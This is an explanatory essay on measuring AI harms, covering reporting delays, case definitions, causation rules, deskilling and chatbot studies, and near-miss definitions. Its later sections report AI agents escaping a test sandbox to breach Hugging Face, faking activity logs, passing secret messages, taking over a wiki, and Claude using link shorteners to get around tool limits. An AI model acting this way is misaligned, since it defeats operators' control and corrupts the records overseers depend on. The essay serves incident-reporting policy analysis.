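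Sometimes nobody can recognise a harm until a researcher compares records. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that many American hospitals used in their patient-record software. Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and found that it had flagged only 33% of the stays in which patients developed sepsis. Doctors may have spotted many of the other cases themselves, so the number of missed stays is not a count of harm. Any harm would have occurred in 2018 and 2019, but a doctor treating one patient then could not have known how often the model failed.

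### Correcting for reports still to come

To correct the recent totals, an analyst divides each one by the share of cases that should have arrived by now. In the example, 50% of cases from the two complete years arrived in their first year and 80% by the end of their second. The corrected estimates are therefore 50 / 0.5 = 100 for year 4 and 80 / 0.8 = 100 for year 3. Abraham and colleagues used a correction of this kind for AIID's self-driving incidents, which had a mean reporting delay of 170 days. The method requires a database that keeps both the date of each incident and the date its report arrived.

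The correction is least reliable for the slowest harms. If 50 cases have been reported for year 4 and half are expected to have been reported so far, the estimate is 100, with a range from chance variation of about 82 to 122. If only 5% of victims reported in the first year, five reports would give the same estimate, but with a range of about 44 to 229. If every victim took at least two years to notice, the first-year count would be zero, and so would the corrected estimate, whatever the multiplier.

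The estimate also assumes that people report as quickly as they used to. If publicity about a lawsuit led 70 victims instead of 50 to come forward in year 4, the estimate would rise to 140 with no change in harm. For a new product, the longest delays are also unknown because nobody has used it for long enough. An analyst with two years of data on a chatbot cannot tell whether some of its effects take five years to appear.

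### How long after exposure a harm can count

Many case definitions set a time window, a limit on how long after exposure a harm can begin and still count. The 2003 definition of SARS allowed ten days. Suppose a million people start using an app, and over the next year it causes a serious illness in 200 of them: 100 in the first month, 60 in the next two months and 40 in the nine months after that. Another 20 users a month develop the same illness for unrelated reasons.

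| Window after first use | Cases due to the app | Coincidences | Share due to the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| 3 months | 160 | 60 | 73% |
| 12 months | 200 | 240 | 45% |

The one-month window misses half the cases the app caused. The twelve-month window includes them all, but most of the cases it includes are coincidences. An investigator deciding about individual cases would do better with a short window.

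An analyst who needs only the total number of cases an app caused can use a long time window if there is a comparison group. If a million users have 440 cases in a year and a million similar people who never used the app have about 240, the app caused an estimated 200 cases, with a margin of error of about 50.

### Two definitions of long COVID

Health officials had to set time limits in their definitions of long COVID, the illness that persists or appears after a coronavirus infection, before they understood the disease. The World Health Organization published its definition in *A clinical case definition of post COVID-19 condition by a Delphi consensus* (2021). The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published another in 2024, which Chu, Bishof and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2024 National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine Long COVID Definition*.

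| | WHO, 2021 | US National Academies, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | Probable or confirmed | No positive test required |
| Timing | Usually three months from the onset of COVID-19 | Symptoms may begin at any time after infection |
| Duration | At least two months | At least three months |
| Other illnesses | No alternative diagnosis explains the symptoms | Another diagnosis does not rule out long COVID |

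Suppose a woman recovers from COVID in January and develops a racing heart and dizziness in June. Her doctor diagnoses postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a disorder in which the heart speeds up when a person stands. She could meet the American definition of long COVID in September, because it counts the three months from the start of her symptoms and includes the syndrome as a possible form of the condition. The WHO definition might exclude her because the syndrome explains her symptoms.

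The American committee set no limit on when symptoms must begin because many patients feel well before they fall ill again. Chu and colleagues cite a study in which 43% of the people with cognitive problems first noticed them a month or more after infection. The three-month minimum gives temporary symptoms time to clear and doctors time to look for other causes. A definition includes more cases if it allows a longer delay between infection and first symptoms, and fewer if it requires symptoms to last longer.

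Wisk, L'Hommedieu and colleagues (2025), in *Variability in Long COVID Definitions and Validation of Published Prevalence Rates*, applied five definitions from earlier studies to one group of 4,575 American adults. All had symptoms suggesting COVID when tested, but 1,054 tested negative. *Predictive model for long COVID in children* made a similar comparison among 7,139 children, counting those with at least one symptom and some difficulty in daily life.

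| People who met the definition | Tested positive | Tested negative |
|---|---|---|
| Adults after three months, five definitions | 31% to 42% | 28% to 40% |
| Adults after six months, five definitions | 14% to 22% | 15% to 23% |
| Children after three months | 25.2% | 18.5% |

The adults who tested negative had also been ill, and some had probably caught COVID without a positive test or caught it later, so they are a poor substitute for people who never had it. Still, they met the definitions almost as often as adults who tested positive, so meeting a definition is weak evidence that the infection was the cause.

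Wisk and colleagues also compared the definitions with participants' own later judgement of whether they had had long COVID. At three months, the definitions identified 54% to 66% of participants who thought they had had it (sensitivity) and excluded 71% to 81% of those who did not (specificity). When symptoms had to last six months, sensitivity fell to 32% to 46% and specificity rose to 89% to 94%. Participants' own judgement is an imperfect standard, since 23% of those who had tested negative said they had had long COVID.

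The original five studies reported rates from 2.6% to 47.4% in the first few months after infection, but the same definitions gave rates from 31% to 42% when applied to a single group of people. Most of the disagreement therefore probably came from whom the studies examined and when, rather than from how they worded their definitions.

### When each case would probably have happened anyway

The children's results can be turned into an estimate of how many cases the infection caused. Children who tested positive were 1.36 times as likely to meet the definition as children who tested negative. If the two groups were otherwise alike, 18.5 of the 25.2 cases per hundred would have occurred without COVID, and the remaining 6.7, or 27% of the total, are excess. In general, if an exposure multiplies the risk of harm by RR (the relative risk), then:

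excess share of exposed cases = (RR − 1) / RR

At a relative risk (RR) of 1.5, the share of excess cases among those exposed is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 people have a breakdown in a given year, compared with 150 in every 10,000 users of a chatbot. Fifty of the 150 cases are excess. An investigator who knows nothing else about the cases judges each one separately, asking whether the breakdown would probably have happened anyway. The odds are two to one that it would have, so the investigator rejects all 150 cases and reports that the chatbot harmed nobody, despite the 50 excess cases.

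| Relative risk | Cases per 10,000 users | Excess cases | Excess share | Cases the investigator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 120 | 20 | 17% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% | 0 |
| 1.9 | 190 | 90 | 47% | 0 |
| 2.1 | 210 | 110 | 52% | 210 |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% | 300 |

The investigator counts none of the cases when the relative risk is below 2 and all of them when it is above 2, so the count is too low below that threshold and too high above it.

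The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have warned against reading the excess share as the probability that an exposure caused a particular person's illness, partly because the share is an average. The chatbot might have made the difference for 50 isolated teenagers and had no effect on the other 100 people, so that one third would not be the correct probability for any of them.

The other reason is that the share includes only extra cases, but an exposure can also make cases happen sooner. Suppose the chatbot caused 50 new breakdowns and hastened the other 100, moving one man's from December to March, for example. The year's total would still be 150, with an excess of 50, but the chatbot would have played a part in every case. It might also have prevented some breakdowns, in which case it must have caused more than 50 to produce the same total. Even with perfect data on both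 groups, the chatbot could have played a part in anywhere from one third to all of the cases.

Under AIID's but-for rule, editors have to answer the same question as the investigator. An editor with only the relative risk to go on would leave out all 150 breakdowns. If a researcher published the 50 excess cases as a statistic, the editor would file the study as an issue. It's also unclear whether a breakdown that happens in March instead of December has happened "in substantially the same way", as the guide puts it.

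In practice, editors judge individual stories and record what the sources allege. A transcript in which a chatbot urges someone to stop taking medication is evidence about that person, and it can reasonably outweigh a low relative risk. Late harms are less likely to come with such evidence. They are also more likely to fail the rule statistically, because coincidental cases accumulate over time. The app described earlier caused 83% of the cases in the first month, so an investigator would accept them all. In months four to twelve, it caused only 40 of 220 cases (18%), so the investigator would reject them all.

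### Doctors who work with AI

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill after working with AI comes from a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 experienced doctors at four clinics that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. After that, the detector switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the detector was introduced with those done on "off" days in the three months after.

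Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before the detector arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on January 1, 2022. This let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, but their rates could have been returning to normal after an unusually good few months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

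The detection rate on days when the AI was on is also puzzling, because at 25.3% it was below the 28.4% that the same clinics had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But a change in patients or workload would have lowered detection rates both with and without AI, and it explains the low rate with AI at least as well.

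In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this shift is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect was real. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill in this way.

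A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI detector, while they used one, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

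| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

No difference between the first and last phases was statistically significant. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the recovery would help a hospital whose system is down for months, but not one whose system fails for an afternoon.

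The Norwegian result does not rule out a modest lasting effect either. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a fall of roughly five points, close to the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. A measure that ignores polyps under 5 millimetres would also miss a decline in finding them.

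Even if AI caused the whole Polish decline, a but-for rule could exclude every patient harmed by AI. Suppose that 40% of the patients had an adenoma. Doctors would have missed it in 11.6 of every 100 patients before they started using AI and in 17.6 afterwards, a relative risk of about 1.5. Only about a third of the later misses would be due to AI. A patient who developed cancer years later from a missed adenoma could not show from these figures that the doctor would probably have found it if AI had never been introduced.

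### Students and companion chatbots

Results in studies of learning can depend on when researchers test people. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly assigned undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without access to AI. The students then took one test immediately and another a week later, both without AI. Those who had used AI scored higher on the first test and kept a smaller advantage on the second. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. If students chose how to use AI, this last comparison is weaker evidence than the randomized one.

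*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers ordinary study outside an experiment. After ChatGPT's release, students on an adaptive maths platform finished word problems faster when unsupervised and appeared to do better on them. They did worse in supervised tests without AI, but a school that looked only at homework would have recorded an improvement. About one question in 30 was a randomly assigned check on earlier material, so the software's choice of questions can't explain the decline. The researchers inferred AI use from the timing and the type of problem, so other changes in how students worked could also explain the results.

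The two studies are compatible. A student may learn something from a single timed assignment even with AI's help, but may not learn from months of handing homework over to AI. A week is also a short time to look for harm to a student's education.

The longest study of companion chatbots cited here followed people for about a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 (37%) answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people left. If 10% of those who stayed and 20% of those who left had been harmed, the overall rate would be 16%, but counting only those who stayed would give 10%. The study also did not randomly assign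 companion use, so growing loneliness may have led some users to rely on a companion.

Experiments avoid that problem but have been much shorter. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI adjusted to seek a relationship with the user with AI adjusted to avoid one. Over a month, the relationship-seeking version had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. It slightly improved people's mood during conversations, but this benefit shrank with repeated use. The comparison can't show whether either version was better or worse than using no chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addressed that question by assigning people to either use Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for three weeks.

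A result of "no discernible effect" can be consistent with a large diffuse harm. In the month-long study, the 95% interval for emotional health ran from a loss of 0.05 standard deviations to a gain of the same size. If scores follow a bell curve and the lowest 5% of people are in serious difficulty, a loss of 0.05 would raise that share to about 5.5%. Among 100 million users, that is about half a million more people in serious difficulty. The experiment is evidence against a large average effect within a month, but it was too small to rule out a loss of 0.05 and too short to detect a harm that takes a year to develop.

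### Keeping a record of exposure

People who use one chatbot for a year may use a dozen different models. Suppose that one monthly version doubles the risk of a breakdown during the month it is in service, and that the other eleven have no effect. A researcher who knows only that people used the chatbot that year will find a relative risk of 13/12, or about 1.08, and an excess share of 8%. Knowing which version each person used each month would let the researcher find the relative risk of 2 for the faulty version. If the harm took three months to appear, the researcher would blame the wrong version, even with accurate monthly records, unless they allowed for the delay.

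To make that analysis possible, a company would have to keep the following for each conversation:

- a stable code in place of the user's name
- the date and length of the conversation
- the exact model version
- the hidden instructions, memory features and safety filters in use
- any experiment that gave this user a different version from other people

Records of when each person used a chatbot, and which version, have to last as long as the harm takes to appear. If a company deletes them after 30 days, a user who recognises a problem two years later cannot find out which version caused it. The company doesn't need to keep the text of the conversations, which makes long storage easier to justify, although a record of when someone talks to a companion chatbot is still sensitive.

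Logs record what people used but rarely what happened to them afterwards. To find out, researchers need to enrol a group of users, called a cohort, before any harm appears and follow them all, including those who stop using the product. They could ask new users to join in their first week, survey them every few months, and seek permission to link their answers to the company's logs and to medical records. A company that gives each update to a random half of its users first could do this within the cohort and compare the two halves, but the comparison would end once everyone had the update. To detect harms that take longer to appear, the company would have to keep some users on the old version for months, which would be hard to defend if the update fixed a known danger.

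## Near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly cleared the high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the US government set up a national programme to collect reports of close calls.

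Near misses are also more common than accidents, so a change in the danger shows up in them sooner. Suppose a factory has two serious injuries and 200 close calls in an average year, and then the danger doubles. Four serious injuries the next year would not be convincing evidence of the change, because an unchanged factory would have four or more in about one year in seven. A rise to 400 close calls would be convincing, as long as workers were reporting them as readily as before.

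"Could have caused harm" has no natural boundary. If a driver drifts across the centre line, the nearest oncoming car may be one second away, ten seconds away, or not there at all. The mistake is the same in each case, and in each case it would have killed someone if enough other circumstances had been different. A definition of a near miss has to specify how far circumstances may differ from what actually happened.

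### Three boundaries

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, sorts events into tiers to account for near misses. An accident involves a death, a serious injury, major damage to the aircraft or a missing aircraft. An incident is anything short of an accident that affects or could affect safe operation. Between them is the serious incident, whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. According to a note in the annex, an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result.

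The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which maintains the annex, gives investigators examples of serious incidents, such as a near collision that required an avoiding manoeuvre. For other cases, it suggests that investigators imagine the most credible way the event could have become an accident, then look at the defences that remained. The event was serious if few or no defences remained, or if only luck prevented the accident, but not if several defences would have had to fail together. Countries must investigate serious incidents involving all but the lightest aircraft, while lesser incidents usually need only a report.

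The World Health Organization's definition of a near miss in maternity care relies on what happened to the patient, not on imagined outcomes. *Maternal near miss* (Say, Souza and Pattinson, 2009) defines the term as a woman who nearly died but survived a complication during pregnancy, childbirth or the 42 days after the pregnancy ended. She must have had at least one of 25 markers of organ failure: 11 clinical signs, such as shock, eight laboratory results, and six treatments, such as a transfusion of five or more units of blood. These women have already suffered serious harm, so "near miss" here refers to death.

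Cecatti, Souza and colleagues (2011) tested the criteria on 673 severely ill women in a Brazilian intensive care unit. The criteria identified all 18 women who died and 194 who survived. They also identified 119 of the 120 women who had organ failure according to an established intensive-care score. One of the markers is resuscitation, which hospitals often attempt on dying patients, so identifying every death is a less demanding test than it sounds.

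The criteria worked less well in a rural referral hospital in Tanzania. *Applicability of the WHO Maternal Near Miss Criteria in a Low-Resource Setting* (Nelissen, Mduma and colleagues, 2013) found that staff there could use all the clinical signs but only a quarter of the laboratory tests and half of the treatment markers. The standard criteria identified 60 near misses over two years, while a locally adapted version identified 216. Part of the difference came from diagnoses the researchers had added, and part from the transfusion threshold. In a hospital without a blood bank, a woman who needs five units may get only two, so she falls below the threshold. Nelissen and colleagues recommended lowering it to two units in such hospitals.

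AI companies could have the same problem. If they count a near miss whenever a monitor stops an agent, a company with good monitors will record hundreds, while one with no monitors will record none. Like the transfusion marker, the count would partly measure the resources available to respond.

AIID's rule depends on what prevented the harm. According to Atherton and McGregor, a near harm occurs when an AI system helps create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but something independent of the system prevents the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually isn't one, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

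### When the safeguard works

The three approaches differ most clearly when a safeguard works. The table applies each, by analogy, to a factory robot.

| What happens | Aviation's test | WHO's approach | AIID's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's last working sensor stops it a centimetre from a worker's hand | Serious incident | Not a near miss | Usually not a near harm |
| The sensor fails and a colleague cuts the power | Serious incident | Not a near miss | Near harm |
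| A sensor stops the robot, with two other barriers still in place | Incident at most | Not a near miss | Usually not a near harm |
| The robot crushes the worker, and surgeons save his life | Accident | Near miss | Incident |

AIID's rule excludes many events in which a safeguard worked. Without the rule, every chatbot refusal and every automatic stop could count as a near miss. The rule also suits an archive of public reports, because newspapers seldom cover events in which a sensor worked properly.

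The same rule would work badly for a company's internal records. Suppose the robot's sensor fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The company should expect about one injury a year at a factory where workers get in the robot's way 1,000 times a year, and about ten at a factory where they do so 10,000 times. If its log left out successful stops, the two factories would look the same until people started getting hurt. Aviation's test keeps this information where it matters most, in cases where the last safeguard was the one that worked.

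It can also be hard to tell whether a safeguard is built in, because Atherton and McGregor allow an "AI system" to include human operators and organisational workflows. A bank employee who stops a fraudulent transfer is plainly outside the fraudster's voice-cloning system. But if a company pays someone to approve each action an agent proposes, and that person rejects a dangerous one, editors could reasonably disagree about whether the approver is part of the system. An editor who thinks so would leave the event out.

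### Runway incursions

A change in definition can more than double a count of near misses, as one did for the count of AIDS cases in 1993. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to count a runway incursion only if an aircraft, vehicle, person or object on the ground created a collision hazard or a loss of required separation from an aircraft that was taking off or landing. On October 1, 2007, the start of the 2008 fiscal year, it adopted ICAO's definition, which covers any incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway. The new definition included cases that the FAA had previously classified as "surface incidents", such as a maintenance truck crossing the line onto an empty runway.

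The FAA grades incursions from A, in which the aircraft narrowly avoided a collision, to D, which has no immediate safety consequences. Its figures for those years were:

| Fiscal year | Old definition | New definition | Grades A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 370 | 891 | 24 |
| 2008 | – | 1,009 | 25 |
| 2009 | – | 951 | 12 |
| 2010 | – | 966 | 6 |

Under a single definition, the total rose 13% from 2007 to 2008. The published totals, which used different definitions, rose 173%. The FAA could make the two years comparable because it had kept records of surface incidents all along and could reclassify them. If it had discarded the events that fell below the old threshold, later analysts could not have recovered them.

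The new definition added events at the bottom of the severity scale. Because incursions were graded, this did not affect the most important part of the series, the number in the top two grades. Between 2008 and 2010, total incursions fell by 4% and the most serious ones by 76%. Severity grades involve judgement, but a regulator who watched only the total would have missed a large apparent improvement.

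### Do near misses predict disasters?

The case for collecting near misses often rests on the accident pyramid. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Frank Bird's 1969 study of about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies gave a different pyramid, with 600 near misses, 30 cases of property damage and 10 minor injuries for each serious injury.

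These ratios aren't fixed, because they depend on how minor an event can be and still count. In 2007, about one runway incursion in 15 was serious under the old definition and about one in 37 under the new one, even though the runways were equally dangerous. Nobody can check Heinrich's figure, because the original records have not survived.

The claim that minor and major events share causes is more useful and has some support. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004), in *Accident versus near miss causation*, compared the causes of British railway events that ended in injury or death, in damage, or in a near miss. Only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between the three groups. Small differences could have gone undetected, and the staff who described the events may have given similar explanations whatever the outcome. Still, the result suggests that railway managers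 could learn about causes without waiting for injuries.

There is also evidence that minor events can predict major ones at the same workplace. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with more lower-severity injuries were more likely to have a later death. Most of those events were injuries rather than near misses, so the study supports the upper part of the pyramid better than its base.

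Other industries show no such pattern, or show the reverse. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that in Finnish construction, years with more non-fatal accidents tended to have fewer fatal ones. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. The airline comparison is weak because fatal crashes are so rare, but an obvious explanation is that careful airlines report more of their incidents and crash less.

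The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 workers, shows what can happen when managers watch the wrong minor events. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. But slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a drop in injuries doesn't show whether a tank keeps overfilling.

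A near miss is informative about a disaster when the same mechanism could produce both. We would learn little about the chance that an AI agent will break into a hospital's computers from a thousand wrong answers about film stars, but we might learn much more from a hundred attempts by agents to get around their restrictions.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models got into Hugging Face's systems in a breach that began during an internal OpenAI test. This was an actual incident for Hugging Face, but at most a near miss in terms of the mass casualties and billion-dollar losses that California's law is mainly designed to cover.

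On August 10 a California emergency services official told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agency later explained that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the definition clause by clause. Only the clause on deception could apply, and it has three conditions:

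- The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, because public accounts in July did not say whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- It must have done so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. They thought the breach arguably qualified, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and not inviting an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly and says that it covers this kind of test.
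- The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest condition to meet, given the limited financial loss and the absence of injuries.

In late August the research nonprofit METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and left one another secret messages. Those findings make the first condition, deception, much easier to argue than it was when the official spoke, though they don't settle the third. Unlike the measles definition, California's law has no tier for suspected cases, so a company has to decide whether an event qualifies before anyone has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires in advance the information that a report is meant to produce.

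OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch consider the breach reportable, while Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, argue that the duty is unclear because the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) adds that the case raises the question of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from testing.

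European rules mention near misses, but not in the reporting duty. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) points out that the term does not appear in the AI Act but appears three times in the code of practice that OpenAI and other developers have signed. Under the code, companies must consider near misses when they identify risks, and may have to reassess their safety framework or update a model's safety report because of them. The regulator may therefore never learn of near misses that companies are supposed to know about.

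This makes official reports hard to count. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki and used it as a message board. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman on September 7 saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, which Hennis took to be about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on September 18, says that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. The spokesman may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face. An outsider could have counted either one or two reports from OpenAI that month.

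Euractiv also describes a case closer to a true near miss. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt. It filed no formal report. If the researchers are right, a threshold based on serious harm excluded an attempted intrusion by OpenAI's agents two months before a successful one.

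OpenAI has since asked California to widen its law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the proposed wording, which would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" would extend the law to near misses, but it would again leave the definition without a clear limit. On one reading, it would cover an agent that guesses a single password and fails.

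### Anthropic's disclosures and the federal guidance

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security breaches it had reported in July and September. The company briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

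In the best-documented example, a model that was supposed to complete a practice form instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the government's response. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, October 16, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance.

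*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the US administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) for highly capable AI. It was issued by the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency (CISA). It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or means of oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects no one outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the action counts as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident.

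A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The agencies therefore judge a near miss by how close it came to a loss of control, while AIID judges it by how close it came to harm. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and the barrier holds, AIID's editors would probably exclude the event on two grounds, that it stayed within testing and that a built-in safeguard worked. Under the federal guidance, the same event could well be a near miss. If the agent got out but damaged nothing, it could well be a full incident.

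| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| California | Below the threshold, according to officials | Almost certainly below it |
| EU duty for general-purpose models | Reported, but lawyers dispute the duty | Probably not reportable, since no serious harm followed |
| AIID | Incident, because the agents gained unauthorised access | Unclear, because the harm nearly caused is hard to name |
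| US federal guidance | Control incident | Probably a control incident |

Hoefer agrees that the visa applications look like a control incident. Some of Anthropic's other cases would be harder to classify. Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. This clearly defeated an operator's control, but an analyst would have to decide whether the action was "significant". Claude also worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data. The website's owner had set that restriction, so the case qualifies only if Anthropic's explicit or implied instructions ruled out such behaviour.

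NIST, NSA and CISA leave companies to write their own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses. The agencies list common severity scores as future work. Until those exist, two companies could follow the guidance and report very different numbers, as American states did with salmonella before 1990. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on November 2, also lists sharing incident information as an area that needs more work.

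The federal definition still fits the shared-cause argument better than a definition based on harm. A small workaround and a serious breach may both begin when an agent treats a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task. Whether they share a cause is an open question, and Anthropic considers the cases in its October disclosure far less worrying. If companies recorded both kinds of event by model version, researchers could test for a shared cause by checking whether versions that used minor workarounds more often also went on to commit serious breaches more often.

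### Floods, lawsuits and gaming

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), the AI policy research group GovAI recommends compulsory reporting of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. It notes that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves, even though several places already had reporting laws.

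Regulators would not need to read every near-miss report, because reviewers could estimate how common each type is from a random sample. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and a safeguard blocks an unauthorised action in one task out of 10,000. That would produce 365,000 near misses a year. If reviewers examined a random 1,000 of them and found that 120 involved passwords or keys the agent was not supposed to use, they could estimate that there were about 44,000 such events that year, give or take 7,000.

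However, a sample is likely to miss rare dangers. A kind of event that happened 20 times that year would have only about a 5% chance of appearing in it. This is a strong reason to combine sampling with severity tiers, so that companies report every event in the top tier individually and send only totals and a sample for the rest. Arnold and Llerena propose something similar, with brief reports on a wide range of events and more demanding reports on a narrower range. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

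Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A candid report may record what failed, when engineers knew about it and which precautions they had skipped. Hoefer observes that this would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. The Commission has given an assurance, cited by act legal, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes some of the stigma but doesn't stop a court from considering the facts.

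In aviation, these reports go to NASA rather than to the regulator, the FAA. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up in 1976, and removes names before sharing anything with the FAA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. GovAI recommends trialling a comparable "safe harbour" for AI developers.

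Anonymity is harder to preserve in AI than in aviation, because a pilot who reports a mistake is one of many thousands, while only a handful of companies release new AI models and a report about one may be recognisable without a name. Protecting a large company from penalties could also leave people it has injured with less evidence. A narrower safe harbour could protect the report but leave the underlying logs available to courts. Companies would be less candid than under full immunity, but the protection would be easier to justify to the victims.

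Confidential reports are also unsuitable for measuring trends. NASA warns that because its reports are voluntary, they cannot show how often a problem occurs. They are good for discovering that a problem exists, as United's crew did at Dulles. To measure a trend, a regulator needs events that software records automatically.

Companies could also game the numbers. If regulators or customers treated a low count as proof of safety, a company could grade serious events as minor or make its monitors less sensitive. If they looked at the rate instead, it could lower the rate by running many tests in which nothing was likely to go wrong. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, a company gains by assessing less. Outside reviewers could check the grading by scoring a random sample of events, and auditors could estimate the monitors' sensitivity by planting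 known violations and seeing how many they catch. A count of near misses is hard to interpret without that estimate.

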